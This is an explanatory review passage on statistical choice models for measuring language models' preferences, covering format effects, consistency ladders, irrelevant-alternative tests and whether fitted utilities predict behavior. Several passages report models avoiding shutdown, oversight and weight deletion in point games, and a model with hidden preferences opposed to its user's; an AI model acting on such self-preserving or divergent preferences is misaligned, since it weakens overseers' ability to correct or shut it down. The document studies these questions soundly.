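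If a language model's choices did not fit any mixture of rankings, the comparison to an electorate could still hold in a different form. Chawla and colleagues write of a "parliament of thoughts", but in their choice model one randomly drawn member decides each answer alone. Makhijani and Ugander studied a choice model in which each option has scores on several dimensions, and the option that is ahead on most of them wins. If three dimensions rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B without noise, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A every time, which no mixture of rankings could produce. With three dimensions, this model can match any choice probabilities on three options.

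### Mixing a human's preferences with the AI's own

A mixture of two Logits can also describe an AI system that chooses on someone's behalf. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, calls this the Luce Alignment Model. With probability c, the system follows the human's preferences, and otherwise it follows its own:

P(A chosen from a menu) = c × u(A) / Σu + (1 − c) × v(A) / Σv.

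Here u and v are positive weights for the human and the system, equal to e raised to the utility, and each sum runs over the options on the menu. Suleymanov calls c "compliance" and the similarity of u and v "alignment". A system that always defers but has preferences opposite to the human's makes the same choices as a system that shares the human's preferences. However, a small drop in compliance could do far more harm with the first system.

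In Suleymanov's worked example, the researcher observes the human's choices and the system's choices, and the last column is what the method recovers.

| Menu | Human | AI system | AI system's own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| A or B: share choosing A | 3/5 | 7/15 | 1/3 |
| A or C: share choosing A | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B or C: share choosing B | 2/3 | 8/15 | 2/5 |

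The system looks nearly indifferent, but its odds of choosing A over B are 1 to 1 when C is available and 7 to 8 when it is not. Under a single Logit model, these odds would be equal. Suleymanov measures the shift by cross-multiplying the system's probabilities from the two menus and subtracting: 1/3 × 8/15 − 7/15 × 1/3 = 1/45. A similar calculation that combines the system's probabilities with the human's gives 2/45. The system's compliance is the ratio of the first result to the second, 1/2. Subtracting the human's half from the observed choices leaves a ranking that is the exact reverse of the human's.

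Forced choices between two options would not have revealed this, because the system's three pairwise probabilities fit a single Logit perfectly, with weights of 7, 8 and 7 for A, B and C. Even when the human's choices are known, two values of compliance fit the pairwise data, 1/2 with opposed preferences and 0 with near-indifference. Only the choices from the menu of three options rule out a compliance of 0.

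When the researcher sees only the system's choices, the two sets of weights are still generically identifiable from menus of different sizes if there are at least four options. But the choices don't show which set belongs to the human, so the researcher can't distinguish a compliance of 0.3 from one of 0.7.

Suleymanov's results are mathematical, and applying them to language models requires care because the method attributes every change in the odds to a second set of preferences. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed some language models' odds by a factor of about 15, even though there was no human principal whose preferences could have entered the mixture. A researcher can check for this problem because, under the Luce Alignment Model, every pair of menus that reveals a shift in the odds must give the same value for compliance.

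## Experiments that change the question and keep the language model fixed

The choice models described so far deal with answers that vary when a researcher repeats a question. But some errors stay the same on every repeat because they come from the question itself. To measure these errors, researchers keep the same language model and change how they ask the question.

### Errors that repeats do not remove

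Suppose a language model has no preference between A and B but picks whichever option comes first 60% of the time. A researcher who lists A first in 1,000 trials will see about 600 choices of A, and a binomial test will reject indifference with a p-value far below 0.001. A second researcher who lists B first will find equally strong evidence for B. Both have measured a choice probability precisely, but their results come from the order of the options and give no information about the language model's preference.

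Using each order in half the trials averages this error out. Nobody can list every possible wording, though, so a researcher has to try several and hope that they are typical. Let s be the standard deviation of the choice probability across versions of the question, and let v be the variance of a single answer to one version, which is about 0.25 for a close pair. With m versions and n repeats of each, the standard error of the average is

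√(s²/m + v/(mn)).

Extra repeats shrink only the second term. If s is 0.10, asking one version of the question 1,000 times gives a standard error of about 0.10. Asking ten versions 10 times each gives about 0.06 with a tenth as many trials.

### Asking for the same value in different ways

Some software uses a language model to turn a customer's description of their tastes into dollar values, then acts on those values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such values agree when the question changes. It divides each answer into the value implied by the best-fitting utilities, a discrepancy specific to the question, and random error. The values are the language model's estimates of what the described customer would pay, not its own preferences, but the same statistical problem arises.

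The researchers asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The first asked for the most the customer would pay for one item. The second gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent. If each item has a fixed dollar value U, and an offer is worth that value minus its price, the answer to the second question for item X at price p and item Y at price q must be

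[U(Y) − q] − [U(X) − p].

Suppose a language model estimates that a customer would pay up to $300 for room X, which costs $200, and up to $400 for room Y, which costs $260. X is then worth $100 more than its price and Y is worth $140 more, so the price of Y could rise by $40 before the customer became indifferent between the rooms. If the model is instead asked directly what change in Y's price would make the customer indifferent, and it answers that Y must become $30 cheaper, software using the estimates would book Y and software using the direct answer would book X.

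Ford and colleagues asked each of six language models 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for any set of item values that reproduced the average answers. They gave every item its own free value, so a failure to fit could not come from a wrong formula for how customers value features. They analyzed three customer descriptions in each of the three domains separately, which made nine cases per model. For five of the models, no set of values fit in any of the nine cases, and for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, none fit in four of the nine.

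Qwen's average misfit was the largest of the six for both flights and hotels, so its answers were not more consistent. It was probably not rejected because its answers varied more between repeats, which makes any discrepancy harder to establish.

The average misfit was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. Part of this gap comes from the design of the questions. For each customer, the hotel questions covered only three rooms, so the model had to fit 23 average answers with three values. For flights, it had 19 values to fit 38 answers, which is much easier.

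The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the language model. They supported opposite offers, with both results statistically significant, in only 2% to 12.5%. This is the best evidence here for fitted utilities, because it suggests that the ranking of two offers depends much less on the kind of question than the dollar amounts do. The test also assumes that money matters equally at every price, which would be false for a customer with a fixed budget. Ford and colleagues note that people's stated values also depend on how a question is framed, but their study has no human answers for comparison.

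### Changing the format of the question

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, made a larger change. He put 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system's welfare to eight language models in five formats, with five repeats of each combination. The outcomes included shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations. The formats were

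- a forced choice between two outcomes, using the prompt from Mazeika and colleagues
- a game in which the highest-scoring move carries a cost, graded in numbers
- the same kind of game with the cost graded in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another
- a request to predict which of two outcomes the language model is about to choose

Hung calculated a score for every outcome in each format. The scores were Probit utilities for the two formats based on pairs, and for the games they were the cost at which the language model stopped taking the points. He then put the scores on a common scale and split their variance by source.

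His main coefficient is

V(language model × format × outcome) / [V(language model × format × outcome) + V(language model × outcome)].

The first term in the denominator, 0.196, is the variance from differences between language models that appear only in a particular format. The second term, 0.028, is the variance from differences that hold across formats, as when one language model ranks human oversight higher than another does whatever the format. The coefficient is therefore 0.876, which means that 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one language model's ranking from another's depends on the format. Simulated data without any format effect gave an average coefficient of 0.278, and 95% of the simulations were below 0.365.

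The two terms make up only about 21% of the total variance, so this result doesn't mean that 87.6% of a measured preference is an artifact. Another 18% comes from the ranking that the language models share, which the coefficient leaves out. If every language model had the same stable ranking, small format effects could push the coefficient close to 1, because there would be almost no differences between the models to measure. The average rankings of the language models in the analysis were similar, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. But the shared ranking also depends heavily on format. The same calculation for that ranking, using Hung's variances, gives 0.62.

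The coefficient covers only five of the eight language models, because the method requires a score in every cell. Hung had to drop Llama 3.1 70B, its variant Hermes, and Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18% of the questions and gave a rate of exactly zero on every scored question about exchange rates.

Hung also calculated a reliability score, which measures how well a study of a given size would reproduce the differences between language models if someone repeated it with new formats and new answers. The score has the same structure as the standard error above, with formats in place of versions. The last column applies the formula to an unlimited number of repeats.

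| Formats | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

A study that uses one format can't score above 0.12, no matter how often it repeats its questions. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats with five repeats each.

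The formats that agreed used nearly the same question. Across the 15 outcomes, the forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the predicted choices, and the two games correlated at 0.86 with each other. The forced choices correlated at 0.01 with the game graded in numbers and at −0.29 with the game graded in words. Hung had to write part of the wording for the game graded in words himself, and he concedes that an error in the direction of that wording could explain the negative correlation.

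A defender of fitted utilities can reply that these formats measure different things. A forced choice compares two outcomes directly. In the games, a cost of 10 might mean the longest imaginable shutdown in one question and the longest imaginable period of human oversight in another, so the stopping points depend on how bad each scale's maximum is. Two formats could then disagree even if the underlying preferences were stable. Someone who accepts this reply can still use fitted utilities to describe forced choices, but can no longer claim that they measure a general preference that other methods would also find.

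Some differences between language models were consistent across formats. When Hung analyzed the outcomes one at a time, the reliability of these differences was 0.89 for attitude to human oversight, 0.77 for accepting criticism and 0.75 for the properties of a successor system. It was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations. There were no stable differences between the language models on these four outcomes across the five formats, but this doesn't show that the models are indifferent to them.

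### Improving one option step by step

If a language model has a utility function, making an option better should never make the model choose it less often. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions, making a ladder of seven steps. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment, through "A human is happy for ten minutes", to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt.

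The researchers compared every step of 100 ladders with the same 30 unrelated statements. This produced 3,000 curves for each language model, each showing how often it chose the ladder's statement over one unrelated statement as the ladder's statement improved. A curve passes the test of step-by-step consistency if it never falls. Across 16 configurations of ten language models, some with reasoning on and some with it off, an average of 59.5% of curves passed.

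When the language models compared two steps directly, they chose the higher, better step 97.3% of the time. In an example from their slides, Ajayi and colleagues compare the happiness ladder with saving an alligator from death. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose the person's happiness less often when it was ordinary than when it was mild.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the steps help to predict choices. They fitted a Logit formula to 80% of the combinations of step and statement, with one coefficient for the step and a separate baseline for each of the 30 statements, and predicted the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a trial where the language model chose the ladder's statement had a higher predicted probability than a trial where it did not. Guessing gives 50%. For comparison, they shuffled the step labels and refitted the formula.

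| Measure | GLM-4.5 Base | Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Curves that never fall | 10.1% | 80.1% |
| Curves with a significant trend | 87.4% | 58.0% |
| AUC on held-out pairs | 79.4% | 96.1% |
| AUC with shuffled steps | 59.2% | 75.7% |

GLM-4.5 Base, which has not been trained to follow instructions, can fail the first test and do well on the third because the first test requires all six steps to go the right way. If each step independently had a 68% chance of doing so, only about 10% of curves would pass (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). The curves would still rise overall, which is enough to predict whether the language model will choose a statement from the bottom or the top of a ladder. Under the same assumption, a pass rate of 80.1% corresponds to about 96% per step.

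The scoring also favors Opus 4.6. The researchers read GLM-4.5 Base's probabilities directly, so a drop from 0.512 to 0.511 counts as a failure. The other language models answered at temperature 0, where ten repeats in each order mostly agree, so their choice rates tend to be 0, 0.5 or 1. Neighboring steps often tie, and ties pass, so a curve that never changes also passes. Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, and at least 22% of them passed without a significant trend. Knowing the step raised the AUC by about 20 points for both language models, so the gap between 79.4% and 96.1% comes almost entirely from the baselines.

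Another possible explanation for GLM-4.5 Base's results is a falling curve. The paper's supplementary notes describe the model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, meaning it chose better versions less often. Such a curve would also fail the first test but allow good predictions, because the fitted coefficient for the step can be negative. This description conflicts with the trend test in the table, which looks for rising curves, and the paper does not resolve the conflict.

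Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent language models' values are. A falling curve does show that the choices don't fit a Logit or an equal-variance Probit, because under those models an option can't become less popular by getting better. But the majority choices form a cycle only if the curve crosses 50%. When the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the same statement is still chosen most of the time, and a single ranking can describe the choices.

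Flaws in the ladders may also cause some of the falls. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 9 passed, 22 failed and 115 gave inconclusive results. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones if they passed two other checks. They acknowledge that some neighboring steps may be too similar for a language model to tell apart. For such steps, a small effect of wording can reverse the order, and the reversal will recur every time the question is repeated.

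The results are also relevant to Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with size. The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 passed more often than the largest, both without reasoning (54.1% vs. 41.3%) and with it (74.3% vs. 58.6%). Companies often train smaller language models on the outputs of larger ones, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### Adding a third option

Under Logit, adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and some of the language models that Buchanan and Foster tested violated it. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested it in a pre-registered study, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, fixing their hypotheses, materials and analysis before collecting the data.

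The experiments used Jev, an online system that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In most of them, Jev classified messages, for example by what a bank customer was asking for. The task has right answers, so the study did not measure preferences. It shows how adding a third option affects the probabilities of the first two in a system that companies use as if those probabilities were fixed.

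The researchers first gave Jev the correct label and the strongest wrong label, then added a third. To separate the effect of the new label from random variation, they ran each list twice and subtracted the variation between identical runs. Every kind of added label changed the log-odds between the first two. The typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2 to 1.7. With 255 options on the list, the shift reached about 1, a factor of 2.7.

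Adding an irrelevant label, such as a news topic in a list of banking requests, moved the log-odds between the two original labels by 0.20 to 0.23, although the new label received a probability of at most 0.001. Even random utility models more general than Logit do not easily explain this result. In any of them, a new option can only lower the probabilities of the others, by a total equal to its own probability. If the rarer of the two original labels has a probability of 0.05, losing 0.001 changes the log-odds by only about 0.02. Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01, which can exaggerate a tiny change, but this probably explains only a small part of the shift.

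Another experiment added a paraphrase of the wrong label. Under Logit, an equally attractive copy takes probability from every option in proportion to that option's probability, so the correct label's probability should have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.49. It fell only to 0.64, because most of the paraphrase's probability came from the label it copied. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this problem for Logit in 1960, and economists often illustrate it with a traveler choosing between a car and a red bus. Adding a blue bus that is otherwise identical should split the bus passengers between the two buses, but Logit predicts that some car drivers will switch too.

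For comparison, the researchers tested a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by listing the options in a prompt and reading the probability of each. Adding one option moved its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, at least twice as much as for Jev. The log-odds of a third system, which scores each option separately, moved by only 0.01 to 0.03. The larger shifts therefore probably occur because Jev and the language model process the whole list together.

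Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option nearly eliminated the dependence on the list, but the option with the highest "yes" probability was the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Adding an unrelated label changed Jev's top choice on 5% to 6% of the banking messages, so the most likely answer was more stable than the probabilities. Like Buchanan and Foster's results, these results are a problem for predicting choices from longer lists but not for describing forced choices.

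### Whether fitted utilities predict behavior

A language model could answer every version of a question consistently and still not act on the preference its answers express. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by attaching outcomes to ordinary writing tasks.

They first fitted Probit utilities for seven language models in four areas: saving followers of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and enacting political policies. Each of the 28 fits predicted more than 85% of held-out choices, and the average was 94.4%. The utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved for the same religion, species or country. This pattern is much more orderly than the ladders of Ajayi and colleagues, perhaps because numbers are easier to compare than descriptions.

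The language models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Two prompts for the same task differed only in whether this outcome came from the top or the bottom third of that language model's ranking. Three other language models judged the two resulting entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

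Of the 8,400 judged pairs, 3,865 produced a winner. On average, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of language model and task showed a significant advantage, and larger utility differences did not lead to more wins. Turning on reasoning made no difference in the essay task, the only task where it was tried.

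The researchers also checked that the judges could detect better work. Pieces written with an added instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time, with a significant advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Pieces won 61.2% of the time when the prompt called the language model "world-class" instead of "skilled". The method could therefore detect changes in quality, and the language models were not already writing as well as they could.

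Zhou and Ackerman suggest that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the worry is that a language model will work harder for outcomes it favors. But fitted utilities describe which option a language model picks, not how much effort it puts into an essay. A language model that runs errands on its own could be dangerous because it chooses one action over another, even if it puts the same effort into both. A language model might also give little weight to a promise that a sponsor will save a thousand lives if its essay wins, since the story is hard to believe.

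The best evidence for this reply comes from a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman summarize. In that study, language models' preferences predicted two kinds of choices, their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed or null.

Promised outcomes can also affect writing quality. When the promised outcome was harmful, the piece won only 40.5% of the time against one written for a competition with no sponsor. The researchers chose causes that training had probably taught language models to oppose, rather than using each model's fitted utilities to select them, so the effect may come from that training and not from the preferences that forced choices measure.

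Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs inside a game. A language model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told that its goal is to maximize them. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as a period of shutdown or human oversight, or a chance that someone will delete the language model's weights. In one version, picking 2 brings free time instead. They varied the size of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and ran each level 50 times. Hung's numerical game uses the wording from *Beyond Mimicry*.

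The study tested eight language models with six kinds of cost or reward, for 48 combinations. Choices changed significantly with intensity in 23 of them. The study classified only 5 combinations (10.4%) as coherent trade-offs, 17 as weak and 26 (54.2%) as showing none. The clearest case was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted a risk of deletion of up to 40% but refused risks of 50% or more. Claude Opus 4.1 refused any risk of deletion but ignored most of the other costs.

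The choices were more orderly than these numbers suggest. A combination counted as coherent only if its choices never reversed direction from one level to the next, so sampling error at a single level could disqualify it. GPT-4o's choices on deletion went from one extreme to the other, with a large and highly significant effect, but the researchers classified them as weak because the change was not steady. The same problem makes step-by-step consistency differ from held-out prediction in the ladder experiment.

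The 26 combinations without a trade-off are also hard to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices never changed with the penalty. A language model could produce that result, with perfectly consistent choices, by following the instruction to maximize points. The game shows only that the penalties did not outweigh the instruction, not whether the language model would prefer less shutdown to more if no points were at stake.

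Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether language models avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from scoring in later rounds, by telling the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-5 stopped responding significantly to restrictions on its capabilities but still avoided deletion and shutdown.

The study did not fit utilities to forced choices, so it can't show whether such utilities predict play in the game. Hung's data come closer to testing this because he used both methods on the same outcomes, and the correlation of 0.01 between their results is discouraging. The top of the cost scale means something different for each outcome, so a fairer test would fix the cost in both methods. For example, it could ask a language model to choose between an hour of shutdown and an hour of oversight, then offer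 it the same points for accepting each.

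## Data needed to choose between the choice models

With 20 options there are 190 pairs, each with its own choice probability. Logit determines all 190 probabilities from 19 utility differences, which leaves 171 restrictions that the data could violate. Choice models with more parameters leave fewer restrictions and are harder to refute.

| Choice model | Free parameters for n options | Restrictions left with 5 options (10 pairs) | With 10 options (45 pairs) | With 20 options (190 pairs) |
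|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit or equal-variance Probit | n − 1 | 6 | 36 | 171 |
| Probit with a variance for each option | 2n − 2 | 2 | 27 | 152 |
| Mixture of two Logits | 2n − 1 | 1 | 26 | 151 |
| Mixture of five Logits with lapse rates | 5n + 4 | none | none | 86 |

Five options work for testing whether choices follow a consistent ranking, but they leave almost no spare pairs for testing unequal variances or mixtures. Even with ten options, a mixture of five Logits has more parameters than there are pairs.

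Some choice models impose no restrictions of this kind. If noise can be correlated across options in any way, each pair has its own variance for the utility difference, and only inequalities such as moderate stochastic transitivity remain. Many sets of variances and correlations then give the same choice probabilities. Tsai's *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* examines which of these sets remain equivalent when each judge makes several comparisons. Decision field theory with one utility scale and a free variance for each pair is flexible too, because it can match any choice probabilities whose majority choices form a ranking.

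### How many trials separate Logit from Probit

Logit and equal-variance Probit have the same number of parameters and differ only in the shape of the noise. Suppose P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 0.73. Under Logit, the odds multiply, so odds of 2.70 for each pair give odds of 7.31 for A over C, a probability of 0.880. Under Probit, the normal scores add, so a score of 0.613 for each pair gives 1.226 for A over C, a probability of 0.890.

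Detecting this difference of one percentage point with 80% power takes roughly 7,800 trials of A against C, even if the researcher knows the other two probabilities exactly. If the researcher has to estimate them in the same experiment, it takes about 17,000 trials on each of the three pairs.

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The last column gives the lapse rate at which Probit makes the same prediction as a Logit without lapses.

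| P(A,B) and P(B,C) | Logit: A over C | Probit: A over C | Trials of A against C for 80% power | Lapse rate that hides the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.694 | about 735,000 | about 10% |
| 0.73 | 0.880 | 0.890 | about 7,800 | about 7% |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.954 | about 2,500 | about 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.995 | about 1,500 | about 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.9972 | 0.9995 | about 2,900 | about 0.5% |

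It takes fewer trials to distinguish the choice models when the options are further apart, up to a point, but lapses distort the results more. If the language model chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.95 each, Logit predicts about eight choices of C over A in 3,000 trials and Probit predicts one or two. If the language model also answers at random in 1% of trials, those lapses add about 15 choices of C.

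A researcher can estimate the lapse rate by adding pairs with an obvious answer, such as a choice between $10,000 and $1. The share of wrong answers on these pairs is about half the lapse rate, because a random answer is right half the time. This works only if lapses are equally common on easy and hard pairs. A language model that refuses difficult questions and then picks at random would lapse more often on the hard pairs.

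Statisticians had the same difficulty long before language models existed. Giles (2016), in *choosing between logit and probit models*, describes tests that E. A. Chambers and David Cox published in 1967. The tests treat each choice model in turn as the hypothesis to reject, and Chambers and Cox's simulations showed that they need relatively large samples. Giles calls the available tools "only modestly effective".

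### Why adaptive sampling hurts this comparison

Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm mostly asks about evenly matched pairs, which give the most information for ranking. But Logit and Probit make almost the same predictions for these pairs, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch and the two curves have the same slope at 0.50 once we put their utilities on the same scale. Telling the two models apart with triples of close options would take hundreds of thousands of trials (first row of the table).

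The algorithm's optional last step fills in unasked pairs with the choice model's own predictions. This makes the problem worse, because the filled-in pairs are mainly those far apart in utility, where Logit and Probit disagree.

A simple remedy is to pick some pairs at random before the experiment starts, ask about them as often as the others, and exclude them from fitting. Adaptive sampling can then choose the remaining pairs. Options far apart in utility appear among the random pairs in about the same proportion as among all possible pairs, and the random pairs give a fair estimate of how well the fitted utilities predict new choices.

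### Conditions that separate the choice models

Researchers cannot distinguish some choice models by repeating the same pairs more times. To choose between these models, they have to collect a different kind of data.

| Data | What they separate |
|---|---|
| Closed triples, meaning all three pairs among A, B and C | Logit from equal-variance Probit, and a ranking from a cycle |
| Both option orders, tallied separately | A preference from a position effect |
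| Pairs far apart in utility, including some with an obvious answer | Logit from Probit, and both from lapses |
| Pairs equally far apart in utility but differing in similarity | Equal noise for every pair from noise that depends on the pair, as in decision field theory |
| Sets of three options | Choice models that agree on every pair |
| Several choices recorded in one episode | One ranking drawn per episode from separate noise in each choice |
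| Response times, or the length of reasoning before the first answer | A small utility difference from a noisy comparison |

#### Equal differences in utility, different similarity

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) proposes that the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value divided by how dissimilar the options are. In one example, phone plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, plan X costs $11 plus $3.45, and plan X′ costs $32 plus $1.60. X is clearly better than Y for nearly everyone, but comparing X′ with Y requires weighing a higher monthly fee against cheaper data.

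For a customer who uses about 11.35 gigabytes a month, X and X′ both cost about $50.16, which is $11.30 less than Y. If utility is money saved, Logit and equal-variance Probit predict that the customer is as likely to choose X over Y as X′ over Y, but Shubatt and Yang's choice model predicts more mistakes with X′. In their data on people, the chance of choosing differently when a problem was repeated was 15 percentage points higher for the hardest tradeoffs than for the easiest. Adding their measure of difficulty improved the predictions of leading choice models by 10% to 22% for gambles and for payments at different dates.

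An experimenter could give a language model the same plans and the customer's usage. Outcomes described in words, such as a pet parrot, have no known values, so the experimenter would first have to fit utilities to choices from one set of pairs. They could then use new pairs with the same difference in fitted utility to test whether choices are equally noisy for similar and dissimilar options.

#### Sets of three options

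Two choice models can agree on every pair of options and disagree on a set of three. Logit assumes Gumbel noise, which has a longer tail on the high side. Flipping the noise so that the longer tail is on the low side doesn't change the distribution of the difference between two options, so every pair probability stays the same. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C, and 4 to 1 for A over C. When offered all three, a chooser with Gumbel noise picks A 57% of the time, and one with flipped noise picks it 61% of the time. About 1,300 trials with all three options would be enough to distinguish the two models, but no number of forced choices between two options would be. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) cites earlier work on when choice models of this kind are empirically indistinguishable.

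This test is harder to interpret with language models, because adding even an irrelevant option can shift the odds between the others, as experiments by Buchanan and Foster and by Rajput and colleagues showed. An effect of the longer list could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the noise distribution.

#### Several choices in one episode

Suppose a language model has two sets of utilities and draws one at random for each call. Under one set, it picks A over B and C over D, each 90% of the time. Under the other, it picks B over A and D over C at the same rate. When the two pairs are in separate calls, the model picks each option half the time, as would a model that answers at random.

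If the researcher gets both answers from the same draw, the model picks A together with C, or B together with D, in 82% of episodes, compared with 50% for random answers. About 17 episodes are enough to detect this difference with 80% power.

A language model asked both questions in one conversation can see its first answer when it gives the second. One way around this is to have it write one piece of reasoning about all four outcomes, copy the conversation, and ask each question in its own copy. The answers then share the reasoning but cannot influence each other. This approach extends Smolin and Wilder's method of sampling several answers after one piece of reasoning, and it detects a mixture only if the reasoning determines the ranking.

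Answers from one episode are no longer independent, which makes fitting harder. *Models for paired comparison data*, a review of the statistical methods, proposes a "pairwise likelihood" for such data. It multiplies the probabilities of pairs of answers, because the probability of each full pattern of answers is difficult to calculate when an episode contains many choices.

### Comparing fitted choice models

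A choice model with more parameters nearly always fits the data better, so a comparison has to correct for the number of parameters. Two common corrections are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L and BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, L is the likelihood at the best fit, N is the number of observations, and lower is better.

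Suppose a researcher asks about all 190 pairs of 20 options 100 times each, for 19,000 trials. Probit with a variance for each option has 19 more parameters than equal-variance Probit. AIC favors the unequal variances if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 19. BIC favors them if the gain is more than about 94 when each trial counts as an observation, or about 50 when each pair does. With a gain of 60, AIC and BIC based on pairs favor unequal variances, but BIC based on trials doesn't. When the criteria disagree like this, it is best to report the gain along with the result from each.

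*Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* (Drichoutis and Lusk, 2014) analyzed 20 choices between gambles by each of 84 students, and AIC and BIC favored different models. AIC favored a mixture of expected utility and rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people distort probabilities. This model used Probit noise scaled to the range of utilities in each pair, an approach called contextual utility. BIC favored rank-dependent utility alone, with Logit applied to the logarithms of the utilities.

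Their results also show that whether Logit or Probit fits better can depend on the rest of the choice model. Under expected utility, the two gave almost the same estimate of risk aversion (0.677 and 0.682), but the log-likelihood was 10.5 higher for Logit. Under the mixture with the same type of noise, it was 3.8 higher for Probit. Assuming the wrong theory of preferences can therefore produce what looks like evidence about the shape of the noise.

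Two further tests compare choice models when neither is a special case of the other. The Vuong test checks whether the average difference in log-likelihood is significantly different from zero, and the Clarke test counts how many observations each model predicts better. The two can disagree, because a model can predict most observations slightly better and a few much worse. When Drichoutis and Lusk compared noise models for rank-dependent utility, the Vuong test favored Logit on the logarithms of utility, and the Clarke test favored contextual utility with Probit.

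Bayes factors correct for flexibility by averaging the likelihood over all parameter values, weighted by how plausible each value was in advance, so they depend on the prior. If the prior on each of the 19 extra variances is already much wider than the range of values consistent with the data, doubling the width of all 19 priors cuts the average likelihood by a factor of about 2^19, or roughly 500,000. The problem is smaller when comparing Logit with Probit, because both have the same number of parameters and we can give them nearly equivalent priors.

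#### Held-out pairs and held-out trials

Another approach is to fit each choice model to part of the data and score its predictions for the rest. If the researcher leaves out ten of the 100 trials on every pair, the observed share in the other 90 predicts them almost as well as possible, even if the language model's preferences are arbitrary and cyclic. Held-out trials therefore test only whether the choice probabilities are stable. Leaving out whole pairs is a stricter test, because the observed shares offer no prediction for those pairs and a choice model can do well only if its utilities carry over from other pairs.

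A claim about utilities should be tested on pairs left out of the fit. Held-out trials of the fitted pairs show how good any prediction could be. The score should use predicted probabilities, because accuracy at naming winners can't test the shape of the noise. For example, if the true choice probability is 0.90, predictions of 0.60 and 0.89 name the same winner, but their average log-likelihoods per trial are −0.55 and −0.33.

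A correct choice model can predict poorly when its parameters are estimated from too few choices. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated people making 100 choices between gambles, fitted the correct model to each person's choices, and predicted 50 choices involving a new set of prizes. The true choice probabilities explained 60% to 70% of the variation between people in how often they chose the safer gamble, but the probabilities estimated from 100 choices explained barely 10%. Each person's share of safe choices in the first 100 trials predicted this variation better than the fitted model did. Researchers who compare many language models on a hundred calls each should expect similarly poor predictions, but unlike people, language models will answer thousands more questions.

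#### Simulating from each candidate

The most informative method is to generate artificial data from each fitted choice model and fit all the candidates again. To compare Logit and Probit, a researcher would

1. fit both to the real tallies and record the difference in log-likelihood
2. simulate 1,000 sets of tallies from the fitted Logit, fit both choice models to each set, and record the differences
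3. do the same with tallies simulated from the fitted Probit
4. check where the real difference falls among the two sets of simulated differences

If the two sets mostly overlap, the design can't distinguish the choice models, whichever has the lower AIC. If the real difference falls outside both sets, neither choice model describes the data. A researcher can also run the simulations before collecting data, using plausible utilities, to find out whether the experiment is worth running.

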